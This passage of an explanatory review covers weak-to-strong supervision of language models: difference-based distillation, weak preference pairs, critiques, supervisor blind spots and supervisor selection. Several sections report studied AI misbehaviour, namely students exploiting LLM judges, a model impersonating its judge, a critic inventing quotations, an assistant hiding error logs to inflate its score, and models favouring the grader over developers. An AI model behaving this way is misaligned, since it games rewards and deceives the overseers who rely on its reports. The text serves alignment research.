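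*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) uses this formula to combine a small model's fine-tuning with a large model's pretraining. Scaling up fine-tuning mainly made models better at doing what the task asked, while scaling up pretraining mainly improved their factual knowledge. This suggests that a small model can teach the student how to do the task while the student relies on its own knowledge. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) applies the formula while a large model generates text, without changing its weights. The combination beat the small tuned model in every test except one, where it trailed by 0.1 percentage points. The models had to share a token vocabulary, but *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction. It used the difference between two 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to improve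 Llama-3.1-8B, which comes from another model family.

### Why the difference works as a reward

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, explain the formula through reinforcement learning. A common objective is to maximise a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible result is

tuned(a) = untuned(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

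where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log tuned(a) − log untuned(a) = r(a)/β − log Z

Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so the difference ranks the answers exactly as the reward does. A small network won't reach this optimum, so the difference contains only as much of the reward as that network could learn.

Feng and colleagues trained students on this difference, with a penalty for moving far from their starting point. One student, R1-Distill-7B, started at 56.7 percent on the 2024 AIME maths competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the small model's score from 28.5 to 51.3 percent, still below the student's. Copying the small model lowered the student's score to about 50 percent, while training on the difference raised it to 63.1 percent.

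### On-policy distillation from weak models

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards a teacher's. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, built the teacher from the formula above. They used Qwen3-8B as the student and tried three weak pairs. These are average scores in percent on four maths competitions and three coding tests:

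| Weak pair | Better weak model, maths | Student, maths | Student, code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 17.0 → 51.8 | 57.6 → 60.9 |
| 4B model and 0.6B model | 14.9 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 57.6 → 58.8 |
| 4B model with a correct and a wrong hint | 14.9 (no hint) | 17.0 → 18.4 | 57.6 → 58.7 |

Here the weak pair has to capture a direction of improvement. In the first row, ordinary distillation from the trained 4B model reached 46.5 percent in maths, and using the difference within the pair instead scored 5.3 points higher. But the 4B model had learned from a program that checked its answers. The second pair needed no new correct answers, and the student's gain was much smaller.

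Much of the largest gain may also have come from an ability the student already had. Qwen3-8B has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, but Yu and colleagues switched it off. Their student's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 23.6 to 64.5 percent. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) measured 71.7 percent for the same model on the same competitions with thinking on.

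Yu and colleagues also tested the maths-trained student outside maths. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, its score rose from 38.9 to 56.5 percent, above the small expert's 51.8. A student trained by ordinary distillation from the same expert also beat the expert, scoring 54.4, so the difference signal accounts for about 2 of the 17.6 points gained. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the student went from 26.3 to 27.0 percent, compared with 25.9 for ordinary distillation.

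### Rescaling the student's own gradient

In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026), the weak models no longer define a target. The student learns by reinforcement learning from a *verifier*, a program that checks its answers. This produces a gradient g, the direction in which to change the student's token scores. Let d be the direction in which training changed the weak model's scores, scaled to length one. The student then uses

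g + λ(g · d)d

This enlarges the part of g that lies along d and leaves the rest unchanged. If d = (1, 0), λ = 0.5 and g = (3, 4), the new gradient is (4.5, 4). If g = (−3, 4), it becomes (−4.5, 4), so the method also strengthens updates that go against the weak model. Park and colleagues phase in this second effect gradually. Once it is fully phased in, reversing d would make no difference, so the weak model only has to capture the line along which useful changes lie. The verifier determines which way to move along that line.

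An 8B student with a 4B teacher averaged 51.9 percent on maths over five checkpoints, compared with 39.4 percent with the verifier alone. This average reflects how fast the student learned as well as its final score. On Knights & Knaves, a logic puzzle, a teacher with 29 percent accuracy helped the student reach about 88 percent.

Park and colleagues also compared the three ways of using a difference, testing them on one maths competition and two puzzle tasks. Their own method averaged 60.8 percent, Yu and colleagues' method 49.2 and Feng and colleagues' method 37.8. But only Park and colleagues' method had a verifier for the student's answers, so the comparison does not show which method would work best when nobody can check them.

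The method also can't guide the student when the verifier's rewards produce no gradient. Park and colleagues paired an 8B teacher with a 1.7B student whose answers to Knights & Knaves puzzles were mostly invalid. Most groups of answers therefore received identical rewards, so the method had nothing to rescale. The student's score stayed below 20 percent, while a student trained with ordinary distillation reached 40.5 percent.

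### Side effects of the small model's training

Subtracting the untuned model removes what the small model already did before training, but it keeps every change that training made, including unwanted ones. Suppose training in the earlier example had also made short answers ten times as likely relative to long ones. If the right answer were long and the wrong one short, the odds of the right answer would be multiplied by 6/10 instead of 6.

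| Effect of training on the small model | Small model, right answer | Student's target (from 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours right answers | 10% → 40% | 90% |
| Favours right answers and short ones | 10% → 6% | 47% |
| None on this question | 10% → 10% | 60% |

Park and colleagues ran into this problem in a puzzle task, Color Cube. Reinforcement learning had made the weak teacher's responses much shorter, so the difference strongly favoured brevity. The student improved quickly at first but levelled off at 52.5 percent, below the result with the verifier alone. When the researchers instead measured the teacher's change from step 30 of its training, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5 percent.

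In theory, rescaling doesn't change where the verifier's gradient is zero, so it should not add a new objective. The Color Cube result shows that it can still lead the student along a worse training path. Other side effects may be weaker, since on maths problems the student's writing style stayed closer to that of a student trained with the verifier alone than to the teacher's.

The difference can also be large where neither weak model's predictions are informative. If the untuned model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the tuned model gives it one in ten thousand, the formula multiplies the student's odds by about 100. Feng and colleagues suspect that this happens late in long answers. After 40 training steps, a student trained on the first 2,000 tokens of its responses scored 48.8 percent, and one trained on the first 6,000 scored 45.6 percent. A higher average reward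 from the weak pair didn't reliably mean higher accuracy, and the best penalty for moving away from the starting point depended on the models. Developers would therefore need some correct answers to tune these settings.

No setting can remove the limit in the last row of the table. If training never changed some aspect of the small model's behaviour, the difference contains no signal about that aspect. For example, reinforcement learning on maths answers need not make a model more honest about its mistakes, and then the difference would not train the student to be more honest either. The small change on IFBench is consistent with this. The student didn't get worse, which is reassuring, but it also learned little about following instructions from the maths signal.

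### Preference pairs from weak outputs

A pair of weak models can also supply a ranking. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters answer the same prompts, and always labelled the 3B model's answer as better. They trained an 8B model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

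The student's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4 percent, although the 3B model scored only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which came from much larger models with GPT-4o as the judge, raised it to 63.0. Even training the student to prefer the 1.5B model's answers over a 0.5B model's raised its average to 59.3. In a separate test, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the preferred answers from weaker models lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

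Individual rankings can be wrong, as long as the preferred answers are better on average. GPT-4o's judgments matched the rule "the larger model is better" on 80.5 percent of the pairs.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is an arrow of length one, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct arrow. On average, training moves the student along the preferred model's arrow minus the rejected model's. Let the correct arrow be (1, 0, 0) and the student (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is about 80 percent accurate:

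| Preferred model | Rejected model | Difference | Student's accuracy after adding half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0.32, 0, −0.16) | 82% |
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | (0.32, 0.8, −0.96) | 73% |

In both rows, the preferred model is about 70 percent accurate and the rejected model 59 percent. But in the second row, only the preferred model makes the same kind of mistake as the student, so the ranking reinforces that mistake.

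In general, write s, p and r for the first coordinates of the student, the preferred model and the rejected model, and e_s, e_p and e_r for the remaining coordinates, which are their errors. The student starts to improve if

(p − r)(1 − s²) > s · e_s · (e_p − e_r)

The left side is 0.115 in both rows, while the right side is 0 in the first row and 0.384 in the second. If the weak models' errors point in random directions, the right side is usually small when there are many dimensions. With 80, 70 and 60 percent accuracy and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of weak pairs would help. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are probably less independent than this.

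A ranking also doesn't specify how far the student should move in the preferred direction. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per response, and trained it to prefer responses with three such sections over responses with two. Afterwards it wrote 81 per response and turned nearly every word into a heading. If people had wanted six sections, the ranking would have been right to favor more sections, but training on it would still have produced far too many.

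The benchmark gains were uneven too. With the best weak pairs, Tülu's score on the MATH problems rose from 31.2 to 42.6 percent, but its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, rose only from 29.6 to 31.7. Its score on the coding test HumanEval fell from 86.2 to 84.4.

### Reasoning traces from weaker reasoners

A weak model may get the answer wrong and still show a useful method. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step-by-step solutions from a 1.5B model trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Before fine-tuning, the 7B student averaged 30.7 percent on five benchmarks, and its teacher averaged 30.9 percent.

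The student reached 45.6 percent after training on all the solutions and 50.8 percent after training only on those with correct answers. Training on solutions with wrong answers still raised its score to 43.8 percent. Here the weak model has to capture a form of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into steps and working through them in order. A 32B model not trained to reason this way got more answers right than the 1.5B reasoner but was a worse teacher. Its student scored 67.2 percent on MATH, while the 1.5B model's student scored 71.2 percent.

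If the reasoner is too weak, its solutions can make the student worse. Training on unfiltered solutions from a 0.5B reasoner lowered the same student's MATH score from 60.2 to 52.0 percent. Keeping only solutions with correct answers raised the score to 69.2 percent, but this filtering requires knowing the answers.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the students on science questions from GPQA, although all the training problems were in maths. The 7B student improved from 14.1 to 31.8 percent with unfiltered solutions. Guessing among four options would give 25 percent, so some of this gain may come from answering in the expected form. A 14B student taught by a 7B reasoner stayed at 28.3 percent with unfiltered solutions and rose to 33.8 percent with correct ones.

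Weak reasoning may help less when the student already reasons well. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7B model and a 4B model take turns writing one chain of reasoning, without changing the 4B model's weights. The 4B model solved 96.9 percent of the maths problems alone, 93.0 percent with an untrained 1.7B partner, and 89.8 percent with a partner trained in the ordinary way to solve problems. With a partner trained specifically to take turns, it solved 96.1 percent, and accuracy on logical-reasoning questions rose from 81.2 to 82.8 percent. Each test had 128 questions, so that gain is only about two questions.

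### Weak critiques distilled into the student

A critic has even less to do, since it needs only to point to an error or suggest something to check. In Jin and colleagues' method, the strong model answers a question, a weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model revises it. If the revision is correct and the critique is relevant, the strong model trains to give the same probabilities without the critique as it gives with it. As in refinement with in-context examples, the training target comes from the strong model itself.

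With a 3.8B critic, Phi-4-14B improved from 61.6 to 68.7 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following. In a second experiment, a 1.7B critic helped a 4B model improve from 38.2 to 42.7 percent on 121 GPQA questions. By the last round of training, however, the score had fallen to 39.3 percent.

Before training any model this way, Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of the critiques mattered. They gave Phi-4-14B 16 attempts at each question and counted how often at least one was correct:

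| Attempts | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Revised with the weak model's critiques | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Revised with the worst critiques | 83.3% | 88.0% |

For the last row, the researchers chose critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where any existed. These critiques eliminated the whole gain on GPQA-Diamond but little of it on IFEval, which suggests that most of the IFEval improvement came from having a chance to revise. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so the critic's own contribution is uncertain.

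The training method also relies on correct answers to decide which critiques to keep. Without them, developers would have to judge whether each revision was an improvement. Both training experiments tested the student on the kind of task it had trained on, so they don't show whether learning from critiques in one domain helps in another.

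## What happens where the supervisor is blind?

Critiques, rankings and differences between weak models all depend on the weak models detecting something about the behaviour in question. A *blind spot* is a set of inputs or attributes on which the weak supervisor can't tell good behaviour from bad. Average scores can hide what the student does there. Suppose a medical assistant answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor can only guess on the 50 that concern drug interactions:

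| | Right on 950 other questions | Right on 50 drug-interaction questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 855 | 25 | 88.0% |
| Student A | 912 | 40 | 95.2% |
| Student B | 942 | 10 | 95.2% |

If the ceiling is 98 percent, both students have a PGR of 0.72, but student B gets four out of five drug-interaction questions wrong. Testing the students against the supervisor's labels wouldn't reveal this either, because the supervisor guessed on those 50 questions.

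*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors and training data biased by an imbalance between groups. As a remedy, it proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. That makes sense if the student's confident answers are mostly right, but this may not hold where the supervisor is blind.

### Confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

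In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such errors. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 human preferences about safety, used it to relabel another 5,000 pairs of responses, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those labels. They then tested both models on 5,000 more human-labeled pairs.

The supervisor learned either by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses or by RLHF. The student learned either by SFT or by reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward model learns from the weak labels. The researchers ran the four resulting pipelines on two datasets.

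They used the probabilities each model gave to the two responses to calculate its confidence in the one people preferred. A model agrees with people when this confidence is above 0.5. In a *blind-spot error*, the student is confidently wrong where the supervisor is unsure, meaning that the student's confidence is below 0.25 and the supervisor's is between 0.25 and 0.75.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Student's variance | Blind-spot share of student's errors |
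|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.014 | 0.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.016 | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.014 | 0.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.088 | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → SFT | 0.025 | 2.3% |
| HH-RLHF | SFT → RLAIF | 0.041 | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → SFT | 0.025 | 4.0% |
| HH-RLHF | RLHF → RLAIF | 0.050 | 7.3% |

The variance comes from an upper bound on the student's error:

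student's error ≤ (√supervisor's error + √misfit)²

A larger misfit raises this bound, whereas in the theorem of Charikar and colleagues it lowers the student's error. The new bound requires neither convexity nor realizability, so it must also hold when all of the student's disagreements with the supervisor are mistakes, which makes it loose. In the original essay example, where the supervisor's error was 0.36 and the misfit was 0.2304, the bound is 1.17, but the student's actual error was 0.13.

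Osooli and colleagues split both terms into bias, variance and covariance:

supervisor's error = (difference in means)² + variance of supervisor + variance of truth − 2 × covariance of supervisor and truth

misfit = (difference in means)² + variance of student + variance of supervisor − 2 × covariance of student and supervisor

Of the quantities compared, the student's variance had the highest rank correlation with the blind-spot share, at 0.93 over the eight settings. The correlation was 0.83 for the whole bound and 0.60 for the covariance of student and supervisor. Without the most extreme setting, the correlation for the student's variance was still 0.89.

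This is weak evidence for an early-warning signal. The students were wrong on 47 to 56 percent of the test pairs, so by this measure they had learned almost nothing about which response people prefer. A student that guesses with strong confidence will make many confident errors everywhere, including where its supervisor is unsure. The figures for the most extreme setting are also hard to reconcile. The student's confidence was below 0.2 on at least 847 of the 5,000 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of at least 0.136, but the paper reports 0.117. The researchers also did not test whether reducing the variance would reduce the errors.

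The measure also leaves out cases where the supervisor is confidently wrong, a worse kind of blindness because it can't be detected from the labels. On HH-RLHF, when both students learned by RLAIF, the one with an SFT supervisor had more blind-spot errors than the one with an RLHF supervisor. Including the confidently wrong cases reversed the order, with 24 percent of errors for the SFT supervisor and 30 percent for the RLHF one.

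### Copying a blind supervisor and optimising against one

When a student copies a supervisor's judgments, an attribute that the supervisor ignores adds a fixed amount of error. The essay grader that learned from a supervisor unable to check facts had an extra error of 0.36, however long it trained. But if a student *writes* essays to get high grades from the same supervisor, and checking facts takes effort that could go into style, training gives it an incentive to stop checking facts altogether.

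Suppose a hospital divides one unit of money between treatment, t, and maintenance, m. The true value of a split is √t + √m, but the supervisor sees only the treatment and scores the split as √t.

| Treatment | Maintenance | Supervisor's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

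From the first row to the second, optimising the score also improves the true value. After that, the score keeps rising while the true value falls. An optimiser that maximises the score leaves nothing for maintenance and reaches a true value of 1, although 1.41 was possible.

Economists have long known a version of this problem. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom showed that people with several tasks shift their effort from the hard-to-measure ones to the easy-to-measure ones. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on this result and argues that the problem gets worse when AI systems use tools, because the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the combinations of tools, while evaluators can add checks only tool by tool. The share they cover therefore falls towards zero as tools are added.

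### How large can the loss get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that if an optimiser pushes a score as high as possible and settles on some state, every attribute the score omits will be at its minimum in that state. They assume that people want more of every attribute, that the score rises with every attribute it includes, and that every attribute uses up some of a limited resource.

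The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the score. The score would rise, so the optimiser could not have stopped there.

An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster. The hospital lost only 0.41, because maintenance couldn't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be made as large as one likes under two further conditions:

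- For any level of value, the states that are both achievable and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- Some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition holds, for example, if value and resource use each add up across attributes, each unit of an attribute uses at least some positive minimum of resources, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

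Suppose instead that the hospital's true value is −e^(−t) − e^(−m), and that it can sell equipment to pay for treatment, which counts as negative maintenance. An equal split gives a true value of −1.21. If maintenance can fall as low as −5, the optimiser spends 6 on treatment. The score, −e^(−t), improves from −0.61 to almost 0, while the true value drops to about −148.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser from changing anything that the score omits, so any rise in the score is a real improvement. The other is to keep updating the score so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. With 0.2 spent on treatment and 0.8 on maintenance, a little more treatment is worth twice as much as a little more maintenance, so optimising treatment helps until the split is equal. Someone then has to stop the optimiser or change the score, and a supervisor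 that can't see maintenance won't know when to do either.

The size of the score's error is also a poor guide to the damage it causes. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the score mistakenly gives a small reward for reaching a stepping stone towards the real goal, and the best policy under that score is to stay at the stepping stone forever.

### When the supervisor sees only part of what happened

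A supervisor may know what matters and still be unable to observe it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, discuss an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. (Leon Lang is a third researcher of that name in this literature.)

Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −5. If the log contains an error, the supervisor gives a score of −5. If it doesn't, the supervisor thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the installation succeeded, and gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3. An assistant that has failed can therefore raise its score from −5 to 3 by hiding the error. If the supervisor instead distrusted logs with little detail, an assistant that had succeeded would have a reason to add needless detail.

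Lang, Foote and colleagues call these behaviours *deceptive inflation* and *overjustification*. They prove that RLHF with unlimited comparisons selects the policy that looks best to the supervisor. If that policy isn't truly optimal, it must show at least one of the two behaviours, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. Developers who know exactly what the supervisor believes after each observation can sometimes infer the true values. In other cases, several sets of values fit the feedback equally well, and choosing the wrong one can lead to a much worse policy.

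### How a small blind spot grows

Testing a supervisor before the student is trained doesn't show how accurate it will be during that training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model can be accurate on the responses it learned from, but optimisation changes which responses the student writes, and many of the new ones may be unlike any the reward model has seen.

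Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this with small Qwen2.5 models that learned to solve GSM8K maths problems by reinforcement learning. Another language model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer, and its verdict was the reward. These are results for the half-billion-parameter student:

| Source of reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Student's accuracy, before → after 150 steps |
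|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |

The judges' weights never changed, but the student learned to write more of the wrong answers that they accept. These were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was correct except the last sum, 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The last row shows that this student was slow to improve even with correct rewards, so the best judge wasn't the reason it made no progress under that judge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter student, correct rewards raised accuracy by about 5 points, while no judge produced a clear gain.

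*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar result for a 4-billion-parameter model that trained on its own verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 percent.

All the judges in the table are larger than the student, so a supervisor doesn't have to be weaker to be exploitable. Wang found that students fooled a judge less often the better it was at telling right answers from wrong ones, and found no evidence that the gap in ability between judge and student had a separate effect. But only one of the 12 pairs had a judge smaller than the student, and 12 pairs are too few to rule out such an effect.

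In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with a smaller, weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its answers contained comments impersonating the judge.

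The researchers then added a critic, which was the same strong model with the opposite reward. It read each solution and tried to convince the judge that the answer was wrong. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3 percent for a student rewarded by an answer checker. They describe this as recovering 45 percent of the gap, measured from the student trained without a critic rather than from the supervisor's own score.

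A critic can point out errors that the judge would miss, but it also learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length. When the judge had to give its verdict without reasoning first, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed it. Letting the student reply brought accuracy almost back to what it was when the judge could reason first.

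The same pressure could affect research that AI systems do for people. *automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that if developers train AI researchers to win human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### When a second aim conflicts with the supervisor's

Developers usually train a model for several aims at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked where a student gives up harmlessness when another aim conflicts with it. They used a weak model to teach the student to recognise harmless responses. In some runs they also rewarded harmful choices directly, and in others they added examples that taught only helpfulness.

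They compared each student with one trained for harmlessness alone and collected the cases where the conflict had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their "deception score" is the share of these cases that the strong model knew and the weak one didn't. They counted a model as knowing a case if, after training on correct labels, it gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.75.

With reward models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5. They rose as the gap between the two models widened. Part of this rise is automatic, because a stronger student knows more things that its supervisor doesn't. But in a check with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor, the score grew faster than the share of such cases in the test set.

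Yang and colleagues suggest that the student may detect where its supervisor's knowledge ends, but a simpler explanation also fits. The supervisor's labels strongly counteract the conflicting aim where the supervisor is confident, but only weakly where it is unsure, because there the labels are close to 0.5 or often wrong. Losses would then build up where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student could not detect the limits of its supervisor's knowledge.

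This would also explain why one countermeasure failed. Keeping only the weak labels that were both confident and correct did not lower the scores. That filter leaves no labels in the blind spot, so nothing there opposes the other aim. Training through a model of intermediate size did lower the scores, perhaps because that model could correctly label some of the cases that the weak model couldn't.

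Where a judge can check the answers, a conflicting aim may have less effect. Kenton and colleagues instructed their student to give wrong final answers. Reinforcement learning soon taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

### Does good behaviour carry over to cases nobody can judge?

The supervisor's blind spot would matter much less if the student learned a general habit from the cases the supervisor can judge. For example, a pretrained model may already represent honesty as a single thing, so learning to be honest about easy questions may also make it honest about hard ones.

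The aims "be honest" and "write what the supervisor will accept" lead to the same answers wherever the supervisor judges correctly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a way to tell such aims apart. Researchers fine-tune a model on invented documents stating that its grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another, then observe which it does. When researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, later versions did what the grader wanted more often. That run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show what a student would learn from examples of honesty.

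Other evidence comes from training models on easy cases and testing them on hard ones. In the chess experiment by Burns and colleagues, training on easy puzzles didn't help with the hardest ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) finds the same pattern more widely. On MMLU-Pro exam questions, models trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but got worse quickly as the questions became harder. This resembles the expansion theory's condition that unlabelled inputs need labelled neighbours.

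These tests measure skill, but the hopeful reply is mainly about truthfulness. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that reply more directly in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tried to find out from Llama models whether statements were true, using either no labels or labels only for easy statements about which of two numbers is larger.

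Encouragingly, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B for the number comparisons could also detect malicious computer commands. It ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87 percent of the time, compared with only 67 percent for the 8B model.

The methods did worse when the data contained a feature that was more prominent to the model than truth. When Canavan and colleagues added a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on maths. Nobody would notice such failures in a real blind spot,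 because there would be no correct labels to compare with. The researchers did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, which might do better.

*When Agents Collude* (2026) supports the hopeful reply more directly. It used weaker models to train stronger ones not to deceive. After training, the students kept up a deception under follow-up questions less often. The rate fell from 16 to 6 percent when a model worked alone and from 30 to 15 percent when several worked together. A weaker model can therefore pass on some honesty. But these tests varied the instructions and the pressure on the students, not whether the teacher could recognise a lie. A degraded copy of the teacher that can't detect certain kinds of lie could provide that comparison.

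## How should one choose among weak supervisors?

Developers may have several supervisors to choose from, such as models of different sizes, simple rules, or people with different expertise, each with its own blind spots. The most accurate supervisor may not be the best choice, because accuracy counts all of a supervisor's mistakes, while the student learns only some of them.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

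Suppose the correct grade for an essay is x1, the quality of the writing, and u is again the neatness of the handwriting. The student has a feature for x1 and none for u. It can learn from one of three supervisors:

| Supervisor | Grades | Supervisor's error | Gain | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 x1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.9 x1 + 0.8 u | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.2 x1 + 2 u | 4.64 | 4 | 0.64 |

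A is the most accurate, but the student learns all of its error. B's error is almost all due to handwriting, and the student drops that part, so B trains a far better student. Choosing C, the supervisor with the largest gain, would be even worse than choosing A. C has the largest gain only because its labels contain the most error for the student to remove.

It isn't clear how often accuracy misleads in practice. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in random directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that, with real image classifiers, more accurate supervisors trained more accurate students. Their supervisors were versions of one network that differed only in their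 random starting points, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes, which is when accuracy is most useful.

### Supervisor's error minus misfit

A student's error is at most its supervisor's error minus the misfit, according to the misfit theorem. Charikar and colleagues turned this into a selection rule, which is to train a student on each supervisor's labels and choose the student with the smallest difference. For A, B and C, the differences are 0.25, 0.01 and 0.64, which equal the students' errors exactly.

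They tried the rule with eight small networks as supervisors for MolBERT. These are the results for Lipop, the dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, averaged over three ways of splitting the data:

| Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error minus misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
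| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

The rule picked the best student and ranked every student within one place of its actual position. But every student's error exceeded the theorem's limit, by 0.04 to 0.17, so the difference was better for ranking students than for predicting their errors.

The rule was less reliable on the other two datasets. On ESOL, a solubility dataset, it again picked the best student, with an error of 1.39, but it ranked the width-24 supervisor last even though that supervisor's student had the fourth-lowest error. On FreeSolv, it picked a student with an error of 5.00, while the best student had an error of 3.84. Always choosing the widest supervisor would have given errors of 1.07 on the first dataset, 1.39 on ESOL and 4.78 on FreeSolv, so the rule did no better on any of them.

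One likely reason is that misfit also includes correct information that the student can't represent. A supervisor that provides such information has a lower error and a higher misfit, so the rule favours it, even though the information doesn't help the student.

The rule also needs correct labels to measure each supervisor's error, and anyone who has those labels can score the students directly. So it is mainly useful when developers already know the supervisors' errors from earlier tests and no longer have the labels.

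### Comparing representations without labels

Developers without correct labels could compare the models' features instead. In Xue and colleagues' formula for inherited error, P_s(I − P_w) picks out what the student can express and the supervisor can't. Developers can calculate its *operator norm*, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which is the largest effect it could have on any labels of a given size. A small norm means the student would inherit little error, whatever the correct answers are.

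Calculating the norm takes only unlabelled inputs and access to both models' internal activity, and developers can do it before training any student. Xue and colleagues tested it in three experiments, each with one student and many supervisors:

| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Part of the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecule datasets | Last layer |
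| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 models that turn text into vectors | Two datasets of moral judgements | Last layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Whole model |

The two language experiments involved 52 models, including the students. In every experiment, supervisors with a lower norm tended to train students with lower errors. The norm was also a better guide than size. Among the smaller supervisors for Qwen-7B, the norm still tracked the student's error closely, while the size of a supervisor's internal activity was only weakly related to it. In the molecule experiment, some small supervisors with more pretraining did better than larger ones.

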